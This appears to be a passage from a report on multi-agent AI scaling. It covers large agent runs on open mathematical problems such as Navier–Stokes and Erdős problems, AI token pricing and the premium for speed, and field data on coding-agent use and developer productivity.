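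Teams look better in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which ran several teams separately and kept the best result. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The gain was largest where lone agents rarely succeeded. On a task that involved writing mathematics in a form a computer can check, the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

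This is the strongest evidence that organization itself can help, but the study held only the number of agents equal, not the number of tokens. An agent in a team may work longer than one on its own, which could explain some of the gain. Keeping the best result also requires a reliable verifier.

### From ten agents to thousands

The best team size in several of these studies was close to ten. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both, and the single team's score fell on every task as it grew from 64 agents to 100. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, although total use kept rising as teams grew. But these studies measured different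 things, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

Few controlled experiments have tested much larger teams. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) mentions Agensh, a system whose developers let up to 128 agents organize themselves on five programming tasks but tried 1,024 agents on only one. Companies have already run far larger teams, including one of 10,000 agents working on mathematics. Extending Kim and colleagues' formula to a team of that size gives about 21 million turns, but the formula comes from small teams that mostly communicated a lot. A large team can avoid most of those turns by letting agents work separately and share only a few results.

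Equal-budget tests also tend to use jobs that one agent can attempt, because the comparison needs a score for the single agent. A job that requires reading 10,000 documents might suit a team best, but a single agent may be unable to finish it at any budget. Even if it could, a fair test of a 10,000-agent team would have to give the same huge number of tokens to one agent, or to 10,000 agents working separately, and few researchers can afford both runs.

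## Case reports: large runs of agents on open mathematical problems

In September 2026, OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force.

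### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI began its run on September 1, after its staff heard rumors that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The agents ran on a new internal model that the company had started training four days earlier. They could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. Staff gave the groups different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth while others tried to disprove it.

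The agents also worked on easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Partway through, it switched them to a version of the model that had been trained further. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts.

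One of the groups that received these prompts found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an older model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for about 100 agent-years in total, and each wrote an average of 13 million tokens, or about 41 per second. Each agent sent about 270 messages on average, roughly one every 20 minutes or 48,000 tokens. The agents therefore seem to have worked separately most of the time.

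These averages are rough. Some agents joined late, which would mean fewer agent-years and a higher speed. Some of the tokens may also have come from groups that didn't find the proof.

Forty-one tokens per second is an ordinary speed for a commercial model, so the run's large output came from the number of copies. The run may not have needed many chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that one chip can run four copies of Kimi K2.6 with long prompts, and at that rate 2,500 chips could run 10,000 agents. OpenAI's model is probably larger and would need more, but leading developers have far more chips than that.

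Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

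### A much smaller run, and the Riemann hypothesis

A month earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on another famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, with far less computing. The hypothesis holds that all the zeros of the zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

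Anthropic reports that a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The staff member mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude found the new bound by combining several existing lines of research.

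| Result | Agents | Running time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta bound | about 60 subagents | 1.5 days, after a failed session | 31 million in both sessions |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not published |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion |

The Navier–Stokes run used about 4,000 times as many tokens as the zeta run. Two or three of its agents wrote as much as Claude and all its subagents did.

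The zeta run comes slightly closer to a comparison of methods, because the first session failed and the second succeeded. But the second session went deeper into each idea, used subagents, and began after the first had already ruled out 650 ideas. Claude also succeeded at a different problem from the one it had set out to solve.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. Anthropic had not expected Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. The company has not disclosed how much computing the proof took, so the result can't be used to judge the effect of scale.

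### How much did the 10,000 agents matter?

OpenAI reported no smaller run on Navier–Stokes with the same model. If each agent working alone had one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof, 10,000 agents would succeed 63% of the time and 100 agents 1% of the time. If each had one chance in 100, 100 agents would already succeed 63% of the time, and most of the 10,000 would be unnecessary. A single success is consistent with either case. The real agents also shared ideas, which makes the calculation harder.

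The model had also just improved. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it improved again during the run. To separate the effect of the better model from the effect of the number of agents, OpenAI could give the problem to 100 agents running on the new model and to 10,000 running on Astra. Because the proof has now been published, OpenAI would have to keep it from both groups.

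People also contributed. OpenAI's staff saw the Euler result, judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved the agents to it. The rumor that started the effort had suggested that at least some of these problems were within reach.

Mathematicians had already done much of the work. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite sequence of smooth flows into a single flow that breaks down, but the force they needed was not smooth. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same step with AI models, and by August 22 they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler proof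 did not.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It also says that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

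Scale was not enough for every problem. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI reported no solution to any other Millennium problem. The run does show that a team of 10,000 agents can finish a proof, although earlier tests of teams with equal budgets often found little benefit beyond about ten agents.

### Counting the failures

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often AI solves open problems, because companies rarely report their failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

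Some researchers have published both numbers. Many used problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which range from forgotten puzzles to central questions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

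If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the whole effort cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success. The count of nine successes somewhat overstates the result. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. It proved only some parts or a variant of two others, which remain open.

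AlphaProof Nexus combines several methods, but *Eureka* (2026) notes that a much simpler program solved the same nine problems. In this program, a model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again if the proof fails. The simpler program cost more on the hardest problems, so the additional methods in AlphaProof Nexus saved money but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

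Adamczewski and Bloom's own test is the best evidence on scale, because they gave five models the same 68 open problems and the same budget of $300 per problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose problems that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if solved.

| System | Problems attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
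| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard Erdős problems | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, hard Erdős problems | 68 each | 0 | 0% |

With equal budgets, only the newest model solved any problems, so the gain there came from a better model. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again, often with more money per attempt. This raised its total from two solved problems to five and overall spending from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

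With extra attempts, Astra mostly solved the same problems again. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the other three in only some attempts, at a cost of $363 to $1,384 per solution. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts, about three each. A problem that Astra could solve a third of the time would remain unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time, so Astra may be able to solve a few of the 56. But if it could solve many of them, it would have solved at least some in these attempts. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, was therefore rising slowly at this level of spending. However, the budgets and the software around the model varied between attempts, and nobody tried close to 10,000 agents on any one of these problems.

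DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects instead of proofs. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that constructs an object, such as an arrangement of points, and the system keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The method suits running many copies of the model because a computer can score each attempt immediately. However, finding a better construction doesn't prove that it is the best possible.

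### What a typical solution costs

Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved 32 of the top 100. That is more than mathematicians solved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, almost a third of the open problems were solved in those six months, compared with about 1% a year previously.

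He also estimated the computing that went into the solutions:

| Work | Problems with data | Average computing (FLOP) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | $940 |
| Finding the Navier–Stokes solution | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | $2.7 million |

Navier–Stokes cost about 24,000 times as much as the average of the other nine. At $50 per million tokens, the price Willison used, $110 buys about two million tokens, a sixth of what one Navier–Stokes agent wrote. Most of the recent solutions with known costs therefore came from models good enough to solve a problem with a few million tokens, rather than from huge teams of agents. A few million tokens is far more than a chatbot's answer, but a single agent can easily write that many.

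Binder's estimates are very uncertain. AI companies publish little about the computing they use, so he had to work from indirect data. The nine problems may not be typical, and even among them, the one that took the most computing took 50 times as much as the one that took the least. His figures also cover only successful attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom's figure of $10,000 per solution includes failed attempts and the work of writing each proof in Lean. Anyone planning to solve a particular kind of problem would need a figure like theirs.

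Scale still matters when each solution is cheap, because copies of an agent can work on hundreds of problems at once. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Within a day, it withdrew three of the papers and revised 14, according to Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026).

Binder estimates that even the Navier–Stokes run used only about 1/800 as much computing as training Grok 4. If OpenAI's new model took about as much computing to train as Grok 4, training accounted for nearly all the computing behind the proof, and other users can share the trained model's weights.

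### Why proof checking matters

Nobody could have read everything the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. At 250 words a minute, it would take one person more than 3,000 working years.

People also can't just trust a model to pick out the correct proofs. DeepMind's research agent Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, it solved four open ones on its own, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions graded in that study were meaningfully correct, so experts would have to read about 15 candidates to find one good proof.

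Lean removes most of that work. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects any proof with a gap. Adamczewski and Bloom also used Comparator, a tool that checks that the submitted proof proves exactly the right statement and adds no assumptions. Checking takes only 9% of the running time on *Eureka*'s service, while the model's writing takes 86%. With an inexpensive model, the service proved 670 of 672 university competition problems for 17 cents each, including the cost of failed attempts.

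A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended. Translating a proof into Lean can also be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Astra may therefore have failed on some of the 68 problems because it could not translate a proof into Lean.

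### Proofs that few people understand

A checked proof can be correct without helping anyone understand why the result is true. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Collas (2026) argues similarly that machines now produce theorems and proofs very easily, while the understanding people build from them remains scarce.

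Some long machine proofs do lead to further work. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on its model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about points in the plane. Astra's disproof of another Erdős problem used matrices, and Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural. But such work takes an expert's time, and a company can't increase the supply of experts by renting more chips.

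That delay also limits the economic value of these results. The Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical use, because the equations ignore the molecules that make up real fluids. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct application for any of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, unless people also rely on AI to understand and apply them.

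## Market data: the price of AI work, the price of speed and the demand for both

Most AI work has a price, and AI companies usually charge businesses by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At about 100 tokens per second, an hour of writing costs about $15, plus the cost of the input.

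### The price of a fixed capability

Token prices from different years are hard to compare because newer models are better. To measure price at constant capability, researchers pick a test and a score, find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fit a trend to those prices.

Epoch AI did this in 2025 with six benchmarks. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions. These models successively matched or beat that score at a lower price:

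| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The trend through these prices falls 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure matches the trend for GPT-4o's score on the same science test, which rests on four models released within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 over those months, and extending that rate to a full year gives a number of that size, but nobody observed a 900-fold fall. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent, so they might not last.

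These rates are based on the price per token and ignore how many tokens a model needs, which makes models that reason at length look cheaper than they are. *The Price of Progress* multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used on the whole test. This is one reason it found a fall of only five- to tenfold a year. It also covered a later period, from April 2024, and many more models.

Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall in price each year. *The Price of Progress* estimated this from the prices of open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can offer them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. Because the rates multiply, cheaper hardware and competition together would account for the remaining factor of about 1.7 to 3.3.

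Rates of decline vary widely around the average. The price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. For repairs to real software, *The Price of Progress* had too few models to establish whether there was any progress at all. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* found a much faster decline on small machine-learning problems. The cost of matching GPT-4 on them fell from about 60 cents to 0.14 cents, and costs generally halved every two months, a 64-fold decline per year.

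Figures from 2026 mostly track prices without holding capability constant, so they show slower declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. A customer who always buys a cheap model therefore pays about half as much per token each year and also gets a better model. Noren (2026), in *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million*, cites spending data from Ramp, a payments company, showing that the average price businesses paid fell by about three quarters in a year. Part of that drop may come from businesses switching to cheaper models.

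The prices of top models have fallen too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview cost $25 for input and $125 for output in April 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing*. In November, the more capable Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40.

### Why bills can rise anyway

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a job took one million tokens last year at $10 per million, costing $10. If an agent now uses ten million tokens at $2.50 per million, the job costs $25. *The Price of Progress* similarly found that the average cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

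A higher effort setting can also multiply a customer's bill. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at High effort and $44.70 at Max. Fable also scored lower at Max than at the setting just below it. At Max, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Fable at High but cost $12.82 per task, nearly twice as much, even though its tokens are half the price.

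Agents also read far more than they write. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that, in the firm's tests at Max effort, Fable 5.2 read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote. This reading would have cost about $226,000 at the full input price, but less than $6,000 at the price for text already in the cache. The cache price can therefore matter more than the advertised prices. In *Two Meters*, the blogger paddo (2026) found that cached text made up 67% of the cost of ten days' programming with Claude Fable 5. In September, Anthropic cut the cache price by three quarters, which would have halved that bill if paddo's usage had stayed the same.

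Newer models sometimes need far fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics in which o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with five million. Customers' bills still rise when the added cost of harder jobs, larger models or longer reasoning exceeds these savings.

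### The price of speed

AI companies charge extra for fast service and give discounts to customers who can wait. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists OpenAI's terms for its best model, which give these prices for output:

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5× |
| Background, within eight hours | $24 | 0.6× |
| Background, within two hours | $28 | 0.7× |
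| Standard | $40 | 1× |
| Fast | $80 | 2× |
| Ultrafast, until February 28, 2027 | $120 | 3× |
| Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | $240 | 6× |

From March, OpenAI's fastest service, Ultrafast, will cost 12 times as much as its cheapest for the same model. OpenAI first offered Ultrafast in August, to selected customers and with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), written for the company that supplies the chips, reports a speed of up to 750 tokens per second. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 costs twice the standard price and is up to 2.5 times as fast.

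At the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, Fable 5.2 writes 100,000 tokens in about 16 minutes, for $4. Fast mode can do it in six and a half minutes, for $8. The customer therefore pays an extra $4 to save nearly ten minutes, or about $25 per hour saved. If the job also uses $4 of input, whose price doubles too, this rises to about $50 per hour. Fast mode is well worth the price for a programmer who costs $100 an hour and can do nothing until the answer arrives, but not for an agent that works overnight, when nobody is waiting.

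The price of fast mode is thus a minimum estimate of what speed is worth to the people who buy it. AI companies don't publish how many customers buy fast mode. Part of the price covers the capacity that fast service leaves unused, so the price could be high because speed is expensive to provide, even if few customers want it.

### A $1.3 million bill for coding agents

Peter Steinberger, who created the AI assistant OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, published a bill that shows how much fast service can cost. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that his team of three ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days in 2026, mainly on GPT-5.5. The agents reviewed code changes, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, which cost $1,305,088.81.

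Steinberger said that the same work would have cost about $300,000 without fast mode, or 77% less. Fast mode therefore added about $1 million to the bill. Each agent cost about $13,000 for the month, or $18 an hour, and would have cost about $4 an hour at the standard speed.

Nearly all the tokens must have been text that the agents read rather than wrote. GPT-5.5's output tokens cost $30 per million, so $300,000 could have bought at most 10 billion of them, less than 2% of the total. The average request used about 79,000 tokens, which is typical of coding agents.

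The bill is good evidence of what such a team costs at list prices, but it reveals little about what the team is worth. OpenAI paid the bill as research, so no customer decided that the extra speed justified $1 million. Steinberger called the return on investment "pretty high", but The Next Web doesn't report how many fixes people accepted or how long programmers would have needed to write them.

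### The cost of a finished task

A fair comparison with human labor has to include the failed attempts and the time people spend checking. If each attempt costs *c* in computing and *r* in reviewing, and succeeds with probability *p*, then

cost per accepted result = (*c* + *r*) ÷ *p*

A programming task like those in FrontierCode 2.0 costs $6.72 per attempt with Fable 5.2 on High effort. The model scored 49.1% on a higher setting, so this example assumes that 45% of attempts are good enough to accept. It also assumes that a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to review each attempt. Each attempt then costs $56.72 including review, and each accepted change costs about $126, of which $15 is computing and $111 is the reviewer's time.

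Writing the change by hand costs more than $126 only if it takes the programmer longer than about 76 minutes. A four-hour task would cost $400 by hand, about three times as much as with the AI.

The formula assumes that the model will eventually succeed, but it may fail some tasks however many times it tries. A cautious firm could let the model try each task once and give the failures to a programmer. The four-hour task would then cost $56.72 plus 55% of $400, or about $277 on average. The saving would fall from 68% to 31%, but the break-even point would still be 76 minutes.

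Halving the price of tokens would lower the cost of an accepted change by only 6%, while halving the review time would lower it by 44%. Running more copies, or cheaper ones, makes little difference to this kind of work until checking it gets faster.

AI looks cheaper still when the costs of failures and checking are left out. Binder found in an earlier post, *When they can perform a task, AIs are much cheaper than humans*, that AI typically uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP to replace one second of human work. At the computing prices in his later analysis of mathematics, replacing an hour of human work would cost about four cents. He also compares AI's average cost of finding a solution to an open problem, $110, with a rough minimum of 0.37 years of a mathematician's time. That is about 740 working hours, or $37,000 at $50 an hour.

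The first words of Binder's title are an important qualification, because these figures cover only tasks that the AI completed. Including failed attempts and computer-checked proofs, GPT-6 Astra's solutions to hard Erdős problems cost about $10,000 or more each. But mathematicians also fail, often after years of work, and the figure of 0.37 years covers only a success. A proper comparison would include the cost of failures for both the AI and mathematicians.

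Results for ordinary jobs vary as well. ipcarrier (2026), a blog that summarizes research on the subject, reports that *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found agents 88% faster than people and 90 to 96% cheaper across several occupations. The blog also describes a 2024 MIT analysis in which people remained cheaper for many image-recognition jobs, because developing and installing a suitable system cost too much. That fixed cost matters less for a general model that a company can rent by the token, but adapting the model to the company's data and software still takes work.

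Headlines about AI bills larger than salaries don't show what AI and staff would each cost for the same task. Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA said that his team's computing costs more than its staff. Kowal replies in *Substitution, Augmentation, Activation* that Catanzaro's team does deep learning research at a company that makes the chips, and that a water utility also spends more on infrastructure than on plumbers.

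### Is demand outgrowing supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned of a possible shortage of computing. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, and so had the estimated total for all providers. Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to run a fixed model to grow by a factor of only 3.4 a year. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year, and even a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in about two years.

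But these counts include only tokens that companies have already supplied, so they don't measure unmet demand. If tokens grew tenfold while the capacity to run any one model grew much less, companies must have used smaller models, processed more input for each token of output, reused more cached text or left fewer chips idle. Tenfold growth in tokens therefore doesn't mean that demand for the same work grew tenfold.

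Epoch AI also estimated demand from the heaviest users. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of that range is far above the 500 million per second that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips could produce with very long prompts. Most engineers don't work like those at Meta, though, and Apple's engineers may spend less than their limit. Epoch AI also noted that nobody outside the companies knows which models produce these tokens, and that better efficiency can both raise and lower demand.

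Prices for large models have fallen since May, whereas scarcity should have raised them. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of their best generally available model by 20%. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's earlier flagship at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The successors of both cost $8 for input and $40 for output. The gap also looks smaller than it did in May, because the newer estimate is that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

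There are other signs of scarcity. Anthropic had reduced usage limits at busy times even before it released Fable 5.1 in September. After the release, subscribers complained of using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes, according to paddo. OpenAI's discounts for delayed work suggest that its chips are busier at some times than at others. Without raising prices, a company can ration AI by changing what a subscription includes or limiting who can buy the fastest service.

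Many customers have started to limit their own spending on AI. CERIAS (2026), a security research center at Purdue University, reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Uber could have bought more tokens, so the limit doesn't reflect a shortage of chips. It suggests that employees had found uses for AI that the company did not think were worth the price.

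### Subsidies and profit margins

A list price can be well above or below the cost of running the model. Epoch AI guesses that half of what OpenAI charges for its GPT models is gross profit, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. The price of GPT-5.5's output was 7.5 times that of Kimi's, but on that guess it cost only about 3.75 times as much to produce. If OpenAI gave up its margin, its prices would fall by half, but its chips could not run any more copies of the model than before.

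Subscriptions make the comparison harder because their price doesn't depend on usage. The Next Web reports that OpenAI lets OpenClaw users run agents on a subscription for $23 a month, while Steinberger's agents would have cost $3,000 each at standard prices. Most subscribers use far less, so OpenAI may still make money on the average customer. Anthropic blocked its subscribers from using OpenClaw because it considered agents that run all day too expensive to serve at a flat rate. A firm that judges the cost of AI labor by its subscriptions could face a much higher bill if its provider starts charging by the token.

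Prices are also a poor measure of the total benefit to customers. If a company pays $5 for an answer that saves it $1,000, only the $5 appears in market data. As prices fall, customers add tasks that were not worth paying for before, so the number of tokens can grow much faster than the value of the work. Estimating that value requires records of what firms produced with the tokens they bought.

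## Field data: what firms and national statistics show

A company knows exactly how many tokens it buys, but the work those tokens produced is harder to count, and its worth is harder still to measure. Most field data come from software development, where programmers' tools log almost everything. AI use there has grown much more than the amount of code, the amount of code more than the number of finished products, and the number of finished products more than people's use of them.

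### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labor.

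That is about 25 hours, or one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. The figure measures activity, so an hour spent on a failed attempt counts as much as an hour spent fixing a serious bug.

Usage has grown quickly since. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a growth rate that fits the rise from $600 to $2,400.

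It is less clear what the agents produced. Researchers wrote code faster, and in August experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew significantly over that period, so researchers could have run some of the extra experiments without agents. Agents seemed to replace some technical support. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

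Agents still needed help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, according to The Rundown AI, agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. Success on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks that suit the agents.

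OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures imply. Only a tiny share of the text its agents write is high-level planning, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. As agents take over other work, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time.

The closest thing to an outside estimate of overall progress comes from METR, which calculated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but there was no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, this near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress is much smaller than the elevenfold increase in agents' running time at another leading company.

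Researchers' own opinions are not a reliable substitute for measurement. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer (Quartz, 2026). The tools of early 2025 were much weaker, and METR later found some signs of a speedup with newer ones, but the misjudgment was large enough to justify caution about surveys.

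### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on output. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on token use.

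The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This is called a staggered difference-in-differences design because developers started using AI at different times.

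In an invented example, a developer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output has grown 1.3-fold and the colleagues' 1.1-fold, so the estimated effect is 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. The full model also lets the effect grow with experience:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + *b*₁ × (uses AI this month) + *b*₂ × log(1 + lines written with AI so far)

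The method assumes that, without AI, developers who adopted it would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat before they started, which supports the assumption. But a developer who decided to work harder in the month they adopted AI would still distort the result.

| Measure | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Average per active developer, whole company | 2.09× |
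| Starting to use AI | 1.12× |
| Starting to use AI, plus experience up to April 2026 | 1.46× |
| Two alternative methods, average effect | 1.14× and 1.18× |

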